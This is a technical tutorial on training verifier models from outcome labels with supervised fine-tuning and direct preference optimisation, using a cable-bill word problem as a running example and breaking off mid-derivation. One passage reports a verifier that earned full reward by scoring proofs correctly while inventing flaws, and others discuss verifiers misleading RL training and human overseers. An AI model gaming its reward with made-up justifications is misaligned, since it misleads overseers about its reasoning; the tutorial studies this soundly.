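# Training a verifier model from outcome labels with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation

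## What a trained verifier is and what it is used for

A verifier is a language model that judges whether an answer is correct. The answer usually comes from another language model, called the generator, though one model can do both jobs. Researchers in different subfields also call verifiers critics, judges or reward models.

A language model writes wrong solutions to maths problems in the same confident prose as right ones. When the correct answer is already known, a few lines of code are often enough to tell them apart. Developers use problems with known answers to train verifiers, which then judge solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows yet.

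### One problem, two solutions

Tim cancels his cable package, which costs 60 dollars a month, and takes streaming services instead. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off if he bundles them. How much does he save?

- **Right solution.** Hulu and Disney Plus cost 20 dollars together, or 16 after the discount. Adding Netflix makes 26. Tim saves 60 − 26 = 34 dollars.
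- **Wrong solution.** The bundle costs 10 × 80% = 8 dollars. Adding Netflix makes 18. Tim saves 60 − 18 = 42 dollars.

The wrong solution, a real model output, overlooks the word "each". *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses it to show how easily a verifier can miss a small slip.

The outcome label records whether a solution's final number matches the ground truth, which is 34 here, so the first solution is labelled correct and the second incorrect. For code, the label usually comes from a test suite, and a program that passes counts as correct. Suppose a verifier reads the second solution and writes that two services at 10 dollars make 20, so the bundle costs 16 and the solution is wrong. The verifier's verdict is "wrong", and the reasoning before it is the rationale.

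Both models produce samples, and a sample is "positive" if the model that produced it did its own task correctly and "negative" if it did not. The solution ending in 42 is therefore a negative sample from the model that writes solutions, but a verdict rejecting that solution is a positive sample from the verifier.

### Choosing, rewarding and flagging

The simplest use of a verifier is best-of-N, in which a developer randomly samples N solutions to a problem from a generator, scores each with the verifier and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the generator solves a problem 30% of the time, eight independent samples include at least one correct solution with probability $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94%. Choosing among the eight with a perfect verifier would therefore succeed about 94% of the time, compared with 30% for choosing at random.

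Real verifiers recover a good part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues used one to raise the share of problems that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro solved from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. The newer results are mostly in software. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on AI agents' attempts at fixing real code, each labelled by running tests. Using it to choose among 32 attempts raised one model's score from 67.0% to 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 such repairs. *SWE-World* (2026) reports a rise from 55.0% to 68.2% on the same benchmark when choosing among only eight attempts.

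A verifier can also supply the reward when developers train another model by reinforcement learning (RL). The generator attempts problems, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Fixed rules can do the scoring where answers have a fixed form, but they may fail to recognise equivalent answers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) gives the example of a rule that fails to match "2 hours" with "120 minutes". Proofs have no final number to match, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on mathematicians' grades to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, then used those scores to reward a proof-writing model. With heavy computation at test time, the resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

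Developers don't always need a specially trained verifier for this. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares three sources of reward: a rule-based checker, a fine-tuned verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, and the general-purpose model GPT-OSS-120B. The choice made little difference when answers were numbers or simple expressions, but it mattered a lot when they were complex mathematical objects. The paper recommends the general-purpose model. Because that model is about 80 times larger than the fine-tuned verifier, the comparison can't separate the effect of specialised training from that of size.

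In the remaining use, a person reads the verifier's output. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, which was trained to point out errors in code. It was trained on human ratings of critiques, mostly of code into which contractors had inserted bugs. It caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid to review code did. OpenAI later built a code reviewer into its Codex models. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, and that people at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments.

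### Why the mistakes matter for safety

A verifier's mistakes can do more damage in RL training than in best-of-N, where each mistake spoils only one answer. If the verifier consistently gives high scores to some kind of wrong answer, RL trains the generator to produce that kind of answer more often, and the generator keeps doing so after the verifier is removed. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a system that uses a reward model is "only as reliable as the reward model itself".

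A verifier that is good at choosing among attempts can still be a poor reward for RL. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved best-of-N selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When used as RL rewards, one supported steady improvement and the other made training collapse. Selection only requires a correct attempt to score highest, whereas RL uses the scores of all the attempts. The verifier that made training collapse often scored failed attempts high and successful ones low.

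Human overseers may trust a verifier too much. A person who checks an AI system's work with a verifier's help may be the last check before that work takes effect. If the verifier misses a flaw and the person defers to it, the flaw may go uncaught. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research, describes raters who might always defer to an assistant with a persuasive explanation, which could cancel the benefit of having a human involved.

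*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study of fact-checking, measures this over-reliance by testing whether raters err more often with the assistant's help than without it when the assistant is wrong. McAleese and colleagues also found that their critics sometimes invented bugs, which could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. A human working with the critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone and caught a similar number of real ones.

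The two uses also differ in which errors are acceptable. Trębacz and colleagues accept an over-sensitive checker during training, where catching many mistakes matters most. For the reviewer that people see, they accepted more missed mistakes in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a tool that raises too many.

### The 2021 procedure

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), an OpenAI paper from the GPT-3 era, is the standard starting point. It introduced the GSM8K benchmark and a method for improving models' performance on it. Models at the time made arithmetic mistakes so often that the researchers gave them a calculator.

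They began by training a generator on human-written solutions, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT raises the probability of a given target text, token by token. For an input $x$ and a target $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $y_{<t}$ is the target tokens before position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training set. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each target token given the ones before it. The generator was trained for only two passes over the data, because longer training made its samples too similar to be useful.

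Next, the researchers sampled 100 solutions per training problem from this generator and labelled each one by its final answer alone. They then trained a separate model, the verifier, for one pass over the labelled solutions. Given a problem $q$ and a solution $s$, it outputs a number $r_\theta(q,s)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. With the outcome label $c$ equal to 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the usual loss for such a model is binary cross-entropy:

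$$L_{\text{cls}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,s,c)}\left[c \log r_\theta(q,s) + (1-c)\log\left(1 - r_\theta(q,s)\right)\right]$$

The loss is large when the verifier is confidently wrong. Tim's wrong solution has $c = 0$, so a score of 0.999 gives a loss of $-\log 0.001$, about 6.9, while a score of 0.0015 gives a loss of almost zero. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error by default, and found that switching to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

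The verifier made a prediction after every token of the solution, which was harder to learn at first but less prone to overfitting. It also kept training on the generator's language-modelling task, with that loss added to the verification loss. The researchers explain that this helped because a model that better understands the language of solutions can better tell them apart.

At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions per problem. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, roughly the same gain as a 30-fold increase in model size. Accuracy began to fall when the verifier ranked more than 400 solutions per problem. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which hinted that the verifier's checking was shallow. The researchers suspected that verifiers often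 relied on coarse cues.

The labels could also mark bad reasoning as correct. A third solution to Tim's problem could price the bundle at 8 dollars, get 18 with Netflix, and then subtract the 8 a second time by mistake: 60 − 18 − 8 = 34. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right and the solution is labelled "correct". Such false positives train the verifier to accept bad reasoning.

### Numbers, written verdicts and steps

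A verifier that outputs only a number, like the 2021 one, is called a discriminative verifier. A generative verifier writes its judgement as text, usually a rationale followed by "Yes" or "No". Developers can train it with the SFT loss above, where $x$ is the problem together with the solution and $y$ is the rationale and verdict. Its score for ranking solutions is the probability it assigns to "Yes", often averaged over several sampled rationales. Zhang and colleagues' discriminative verifier gave Tim's wrong solution a score of 0.999, and their generative one gave it 0.0015. They chose this example to illustrate the difference, so it doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

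A verifier can reach a correct verdict for unsound reasons. Shao and colleagues noticed that their verifier could receive full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while reporting flaws that didn't exist. They added a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no change in the accuracy of the scores.

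Verifiers of either type can judge a solution as a whole or step by step. Training them to judge whole solutions uses one label per solution, which is called outcome supervision, while training them to judge steps uses a label for each step, which is called process supervision. In Tim's wrong solution, the outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, whereas step labels show that the mistake is in the price of the bundle.

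Labelling individual steps is expensive. Lightman and colleagues paid people to label 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. Choosing among many sampled solutions, their step-level verifier picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems in a test subset, clearly more than an outcome-trained verifier did. The two verifiers had different training data, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison in which both were trained on the same solutions and a large verifier supplied the labels instead of people. Step labels again produced the better verifier.

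Six months earlier, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had found a smaller gap on GSM8K in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They compared generators trained only on whether the final answer was right with generators trained to imitate human solutions. The two had similar rates of wrong final answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with a right final answer, 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained generators contained a faulty step, against 11.4% of those from the imitation-trained ones. These last two figures are rough, since annotators often disagreed. They also found that verifiers trained on outcome labels agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels themselves. This suggests that a verifier may learn to judge steps from outcome labels alone, at least on easy arithmetic.

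Outside mathematics the case for step labels looks weaker. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested discriminative and generative verifiers, each in whole-solution and step-level versions, across 14 subjects including law. The generative whole-solution verifier was the most robust overall. Step-level verifiers did worse on long solutions, especially those containing a mistake that is later corrected. The step labels in these subjects also came from another language model and contained errors, so the result partly reflects label quality. For RL the question is still open, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), which cites a mathematics experiment where rewards from a step-level verifier alone led to collapse.

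### The recipe

Outcome labels remain attractive because they need no human labeller once the answer key or test suite exists. A now common recipe keeps these labels but adds direct preference optimisation (DPO) to the training. DPO trains a model on pairs of texts to raise the probability of the preferred text relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes this shift among models trained as judges, where earlier ones used supervised fine-tuning and newer ones have used DPO.

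The samples can be of either kind. V-STaR, a 2024 method that V and colleagues describe, builds its preference data from correct and incorrect solutions. For judges the samples are verdicts with their rationales, so that on Tim's wrong solution "No" is the positive and "Yes" the negative. The steps are the same in both cases:

1. Sample several solutions, or several verdicts, for each input.
2. Label each sample correct or incorrect against ground truth.
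3. Fine-tune the model on the positive samples with the SFT loss.
4. Run DPO on pairs of one positive and one negative sample for the same input.

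## Labelling samples by outcome and fine-tuning on the positives

The first three steps of the recipe use an answer key to produce training text for a generative verifier. Rejection sampling keeps the rationales whose final "Yes" or "No" agrees with the label and drops the rest. Most of the problems with this stage arise because it checks only that final verdict.

### From labelled solutions to training text

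To train a GSM8K verifier, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 problems. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by comparing its final answer with the key, then drew at most 16 of each kind per problem. The same Gemini model wrote rationales for these solutions, ending each one with "Yes" or "No". The researchers dropped the rationales whose verdict disagreed with the label and fine-tuned Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on the rest.

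With $q$, $s$ and $c$ standing for problem, solution and outcome label as before, a sample from the verifier is $y = (z, v)$, a rationale $z$ followed by a verdict $v$, with 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The training set for the SFT loss is

$$D^{+} = \{(q, s, z, v) : v = c\}$$

The solution is part of the input, so the loss excludes its tokens, and the verifier doesn't learn to write the wrong solutions it checks.

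For Tim's cable bill, there are four possible cases:

| Solution's final answer | Outcome label | Verdict | The verdict as a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 dollars | correct | Yes | positive, keep |
| 34 dollars | correct | No | negative, drop |
| 42 dollars | incorrect | No | positive, keep |
| 42 dollars | incorrect | Yes | negative, drop |

In a balanced training set, half of the positives are therefore rationales that reject a solution.

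Filtering can upset the balance between "Yes" and "No" verdicts in the training set. Suppose a lenient verifier judges 100 right and 100 wrong solutions, accepting 90 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. The filter keeps 90 correct "Yes" verdicts and 60 correct "No" verdicts. A model that can't distinguish right solutions from wrong ones then lowers its loss by giving "Yes" a higher probability than "No". Zhang and colleagues always trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

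Balancing the training data shifts the verifier's scores, because a verifier trained on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions learns to start from even odds. If 90% of a generator's solutions are right in use, the true odds that a given solution is right are nine times the odds implied by an otherwise perfect verifier's score, so a score of 0.5 means a 0.9 probability of being right. This doesn't affect best-of-N selection, since multiplying all the odds for one problem by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. But a developer who rejects everything below 0.5 would throw away many good solutions.

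Zhang and colleagues also trained the verifier to solve the problems itself, using correct solutions as targets. The positives for this second task are solutions, not verdicts. Their full loss was

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta; \text{verdicts}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta; \text{correct solutions})$$

Verification improved on every task tested. On GSM8K, a weight of $\lambda = 1/4$ worked well, and much more or much less solution data made the verifier worse.

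### Repeating the loop

An improved verifier can write better rationales, so it may help to repeat the procedure. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) did this for pairwise judging, where the verifier reads two responses and names the better one. They had no answer key for most of their data, so they made pairs with a known winner. A model answered a user's instruction, then wrote a good answer to a slightly altered instruction. The second answer served as the worse response to the original instruction.

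Self-Taught Evaluators sampled 15 judgements for each pair of responses and kept one at random from those that named the intended winner, discarding the pair if none did. It also kept equal numbers of "A is better" and "B is better" verdicts and shuffled the order of the responses, since language-model judges tend to favour one position. After fine-tuning Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the kept judgements, it used the new model to judge the pairs again and repeated the process, starting each round of fine-tuning from the original Llama weights. A likely benefit of restarting is that a flaw learned in one round can reach the next only through the sampled judgements, which have to pass the filter again.

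Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and to 88.3% after five. The same loop with human preference labels reached 87.0%. These figures are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the restart, from discarding pairs, or from better rationales. The gain was much smaller on MT-Bench, a test of agreement with human judges, where the score rose from 77.8% to 78.9%.

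One variant used true outcome labels, pairing sampled solutions to GSM8K problems that matched the answer key with ones that didn't. A single round of training on these pairs raised the RewardBench score to 79.3%, less than the 83.5% from manufactured pairs about general reasoning. But the GSM8K version did slightly better on the benchmark's reasoning questions, which are more like its training problems, scoring 83.0% against 81.6%.

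### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning does more harm than an ordinary bad example, because it makes the filter drop good rationales and keep bad ones. In the third solution to Tim's problem, for example, two errors cancel, so the solution is labelled "correct". The filter drops a rationale that identifies both errors and ends in "No", because that verdict contradicts the label. It keeps a rationale that misses them and ends in "Yes", and the verifier is then trained on it.

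How often a solution with a right final answer contains an error depends on what counts as an error. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists read most of the solutions and two debating language models read all of them, looking for the first false step, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a right final answer, 24 contained a false step. The argument for the answer was unsound in only two of those. In the other 22, the model had repaired or abandoned the mistake, made it in a side remark, or made a slip that didn't change the result. So about 16% of the "correct" labels are wrong if a verifier is supposed to certify every step, and about 1% are wrong if it is supposed to certify that the argument supports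 the answer.

The 16% falls inside the range that Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 with much weaker models on much easier problems. Better models don't seem to eliminate the problem, at least when developers also move to harder questions. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators found flawed reasoning behind right answers more often as the problem sets got harder. Anyone training a strong verifier needs hard problems and will therefore get noisier labels.

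*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher rates of flawed reasoning, from 14% of right answers for GPT-5 to 48% for o4-mini. These rates are for a bad case, because the 32 problems were chosen as ones where a small model had only ever reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. In some solutions, the small model went through confused steps and then abruptly wrote down the correct answer. The researchers made it answer such problems with no reasoning at all and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution, which suggests the model had partly memorised the answers. If so, labels are least trustworthy on widely published problems, which are the ones that come with answer keys.

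Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or physically defective. A right solution to such a question gets the label "incorrect", and the filter then keeps only rationales that describe a nonexistent fault. The same happens when an answer-checking program fails to recognise an equivalent answer. Humanity's Last Exam is unusually difficult, and the error rate is surely lower than 16% for grade-school arithmetic.

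Test suites can also pass incorrect programs. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list, and none of the test lists contains a repeated number. A function that sorts the list but deletes duplicates passes every test and gets the label "correct". Wang, Yang and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan on using flawed checks like these to choose among sampled programs. True accuracy fell with more samples, because wrong programs that passed the checks made up a growing share of those chosen.

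### Verdicts that are right by luck

Even if every solution is labelled correctly, some of the verdicts that pass the filter will be guesses. A verdict is usually one of two words, so it is easier to guess than the final answer to a maths problem. Solutions to multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of the structure of models' reasoning, found that a faulty step was much more likely to lead to a right answer on a multiple-choice science test than in a competition with open numerical answers.

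Consider a verifier that understands a fraction $u$ of the items it judges and guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest. With one verdict per item,

$$\text{share kept} = u + \frac{1-u}{k}, \qquad \text{lucky share of those kept} = \frac{(1-u)/k}{u + (1-u)/k}$$

If the verifier can reliably judge 60% of cases and guesses between "Yes" and "No" on the rest, filtering by outcome keeps 80% of its verdicts, and a quarter of those are lucky guesses (20 points out of 80). With five options, for example when picking the one right solution out of five, the filter keeps 68%, and about 12% of those are lucky. The lucky share is larger for weaker verifiers. If the verifier can reliably judge only 20% of cases and guesses between two options on the rest, the filter keeps 60% of its verdicts, and two thirds of those are lucky.

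Sampling many verdicts per item and keeping one correct one, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, can increase the share of lucky guesses in the training set. If the verifier guesses at random between two verdicts, 15 independent samples are all wrong only about once in 33,000 tries, so nearly every item it guesses on enters the training set. In the first example, the share of lucky guesses rises from 25% to 40%. Discarding items with no correct verdict doesn't help much here, because it removes items the verifier consistently gets wrong and leaves those it guesses on. Real samples for one item aren't independent, so this is a pessimistic estimate.

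Measurements on pairwise judging fall in the same range. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter judge. They attributed these flawed critiques to the two-option format. On a standard set of maths problems, they found hardly any right answers with invalid reasoning.

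The rates for judges are probably too high, because a critique can be sound without resembling the one a human wrote. The near-zero rate for maths is probably too low, because the researchers used a language model to find the invalid reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues had found that language models, including GPT-4o, are poor at this when the final answer is right.

Verdict accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge's reasons match those a human would give. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human explanations of preferences into separate reasons and counted how many a judge also gave. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for matching the human reasons was almost 50% lower. In one case, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters, and both models chose the right set. o3's rationale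 was that the other set broke the limit, while o3-mini's rationale mentioned the heading "Under 100 Characters" on its chosen set and praised the emoji. A filter based only on verdicts would keep both rationales.

### Getting better rationales past the filter

Zhang and colleagues knew that random guessing gets half of the verdicts right, so they changed how Gemini generated the rationales. When it graded a solution, they also gave it a reference solution, which was another model-written solution that had reached the correct answer. For the 7-billion-parameter verifier, this raised the share of GSM8K problems solved with best-of-N from 87.8% to 91.7%. During fine-tuning, the verifier was given only the problem and the solution to be graded, without the reference, as it would be in use.

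As a result, many of the verifier's own rationales contain a line headed "Expected Answer", in which it works out what a step should have been. In one example, its step-by-step check found no error in the method, but the final number seemed wrong, so it solved the problem again in a different way and correctly rejected the solution.

A reference mostly helps with lucky verdicts, though, and does little for false "correct" labels on solutions. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in the physics solutions with and without a certified correct answer. With the answer, the models flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions that ended in a wrong answer. For solutions with a right answer and a false step, the flagging rate changed by −8 points (95% interval −20 to +3), which shows no sign of improvement. The models were largely comparing final answers. They received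 only the final answer, however, and a full worked solution like the one Zhang and colleagues supplied may well help more.

A wrong reference answer is worse than no reference answer. When Yeadon and colleagues told a model that a false answer was correct, it flagged error-free solutions that contradicted that answer more often, by 58 points. In 83% of the new cases, it located the supposed error in a specific step of the reasoning. In verifier training, all of these invented errors would pass the filter, because the labels would come from the same wrong answer.

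Zhang and colleagues' other remedy was to train on several rationales for each solution. Using several instead of one improved accuracy substantially, and by more than adding solutions per problem did. They suspect that flaws differ between rationales and partly average out, which keeps the verifier from overfitting to any one of them.

Having several rationales per solution also makes it possible to detect bad labels. Zhang and colleagues kept rationales only from solutions where more than half of the verdicts agreed with the answer checker. If most rationales for Tim's third solution conclude that it is wrong, despite its "correct" label, the rule removes the whole solution. The rule also reduces the number of lucky guesses. With four verdicts per solution, a verifier that guesses at random between two options gets at least three right only 5 times in 16. In the example with 60% understanding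 and two options, the share of kept verdicts that are lucky guesses drops from 25% to about 14%. However, the rule also removes hard solutions whose labels are right but whose rationales are mostly wrong.

Step labels allow a stricter filter. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) compares two ways of selecting rationales to train a small step-by-step verifier. Requiring only the final verdict to match the solution's label left 128,000 rationales, while requiring every step judgement to match the step labels left 65,000. The stricter filter produced a substantially better verifier from about half the data, which is the most direct evidence that rationales with correct verdicts but incorrect step judgements harm training.

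Where there are no step labels, developers can try to score the rationales directly. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) used language models to score each rationale on whether its claims are supported, whether it covers the differences that matter, and whether its verdict follows from what it has established. They multiplied the three scores and took the cube root, so high scores on two criteria can't make up for a very low score on the third. They always ranked rationales with correct verdicts above those with incorrect ones, and used the combined score to rank those with correct verdicts.

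They then ran SFT followed by DPO, with and without the rationale scores. On RM-Bench, another benchmark of response pairs, the scores raised accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% for one 8-billion-parameter model and from 63.3% to 67.0% for another. The comparison covers both stages of training, so some of the gain may come from DPO.

Asking a model directly whether a critique is sound appears to work less well than asking it to compare the critique's main points with those of a human's critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues tried both methods on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time when asked directly and 92% when making the comparison. GPT-5-mini's agreement rose from 49% to 86%. The sample is tiny, but the gap is large. However, the better check on rationales needed human critiques, and the main attraction of outcome labels was avoiding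 human labour.

### What the training can and can't teach

Fine-tuning on a model's own correct verdicts is closely related to reinforcement learning. Suppose a verifier gets a reward $R$ of 1 for a verdict that matches the label and 0 for one that doesn't. Its average reward is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,s,c)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q,s)}\left[R(y,c)\right]$$

The policy gradient, which is the basic update in RL, raises the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward:

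$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y,c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid q,s)\right]$$

Samples with $R = 0$ drop out of this average, leaving only the gradient of the log-probability of the correct samples. The SFT loss on $D^{+}$ moves the model in the same direction, and the two gradients differ only by a constant factor, the share of samples kept. So the first step of SFT on the positives is a policy-gradient step with rewards of 1 and 0. Later steps differ because the model changes while the samples stay the same.

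The equivalence holds only if the samples come from the model being trained and the developer keeps all the correct ones without rebalancing them. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a Gemma verifier on rationales that Gemini wrote with access to a reference solution. Imitating a model that had more information can teach a verifier to produce rationales it would never have sampled on its own.

Where the equivalence does hold, the training favours items the verifier already judges well. If the verifier is right about one solution nine times in ten and about another one time in ten, the first contributes nine rationales for every one from the second. Keeping a single correct verdict per item evens this out. Mathematically, it replaces the probability of a correct verdict by its logarithm:

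$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(v = c \mid q,s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[R(y,c)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid q,s)\right]}{P_\theta(v = c \mid q,s)}$$

The division multiplies the hard item's relative weight by nine. It also raises the relative weight of items on which the verifier is guessing, which is why the lucky share rose from 25% to 40% in the earlier example. A developer who uses it to get more hard cases will therefore also get more lucky ones.

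The reward also doesn't depend on the rationale. Sun and colleagues point out that the average reward equals the probability of a correct verdict, so two equally accurate verifiers earn the same reward even if their reasoning differs. But SFT trains on every token. If a rationale is 200 tokens long and the verdict is one token, the verdict supplies only one of the 201 terms in the loss. Most of the training therefore teaches the verifier to imitate the rationales that passed, whether or not their reasoning is sound.

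The SFT loss doesn't determine which wrong rationales become less likely. Suppose a verifier writes one of three rationales for Tim's 42-dollar solution. With probability 0.3, it calculates that the bundle costs 16 dollars and ends in "No". With probability 0.5, it accepts the price of 8 dollars and ends in "Yes", and with probability 0.2, it checks only the subtraction and also ends in "Yes". SFT on the first rationale might raise its probability to 0.5. The other two then share the remaining 0.5, but the loss is the same whether their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.5 and 0. In the second case, the verifier is as likely as before to accept the price of 8 dollars.

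If the verifier never judges a solution correctly, that solution adds no examples to the training set, so the set leaves out the cases the verifier most consistently gets wrong. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes a similar loss of information when solutions are filtered for correctness. On some problems, a maths model failed often and nearly always gave the same wrong answer. This pattern suggests a persistent misconception, and discarding the wrong solutions removes the evidence of it.

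One of Sun and colleagues' results is consistent with this. They measured how often a judge picked the right response in both orders of presentation. SFT alone raised this rate from 45.2% to 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 53.6% to 53.8% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B wrote five of the eight candidate judgements for each item and GPT-4o wrote the other three, so Llama learned entirely from other models' judgements, while Qwen learned partly from its own. The two models also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

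SFT on positives can still work well. Zhang and colleagues' verifiers, which never trained on a wrong verdict, beat verifiers trained with DPO on pairs of solutions. Only experiments with and without the discarded verdicts can show how much they are worth. DPO needs a correct verdict to pair with each wrong one, so it can't use solutions on which every sampled verdict was wrong unless a stronger model or a person supplies a correct one.

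## Direct preference optimisation on correct and incorrect samples

DPO uses the wrong verdicts that SFT discards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* for preferences such as which of two summaries people like better. An answer key differs from human preferences, and the derivation shows where that difference matters.

### Reward minus a penalty for change

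Suppose a reward $r(x,y)$ scores every text $y$ that a model could write for an input $x$. For a verifier, $x$ is a problem together with a solution to judge, and $y$ is a rationale and verdict. The obvious reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. A model that maximises reward alone may drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$:

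$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

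The logarithm is natural, so its unit is the nat. A text that gains 1 nat becomes $e \approx 2.72$ times as probable. The KL divergence is the average gain in nats over the texts the new model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ is the penalty per nat.

The three rationales for Tim's 42-dollar solution illustrate the trade-off between reward and penalty. The reference model generates them with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the first ends in the correct "No". With $\beta = 1$, keeping these probabilities gives an average reward of 0.3 and no penalty. Moving all the probability to the first rationale gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of $\log(1/0.3) = 1.204$, for a total of −0.204. The highest total is 0.416, reached with probabilities 0.538, 0.330 and 0.132.

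A formula gives this compromise directly:

$$p^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the example, it multiplies 0.3 by $e$, leaves 0.5 and 0.2 unchanged, and divides everything by the new sum, $Z = 1.515$. The two wrong rationales keep their 5:2 ratio. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the correct rationale's probability rises to 0.9999.

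To see why the formula is right, take its logarithm and solve for $r$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{p^{*}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^{*})$ for each input. The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $p = p^{*}$.

### From rewards to a loss on pairs

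Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the last equation backwards. Any model is the best compromise for some reward, and its own probabilities reveal that reward, up to the unknown $Z$ term. The part that a developer can compute is the implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

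The other ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends on the difference between their rewards:

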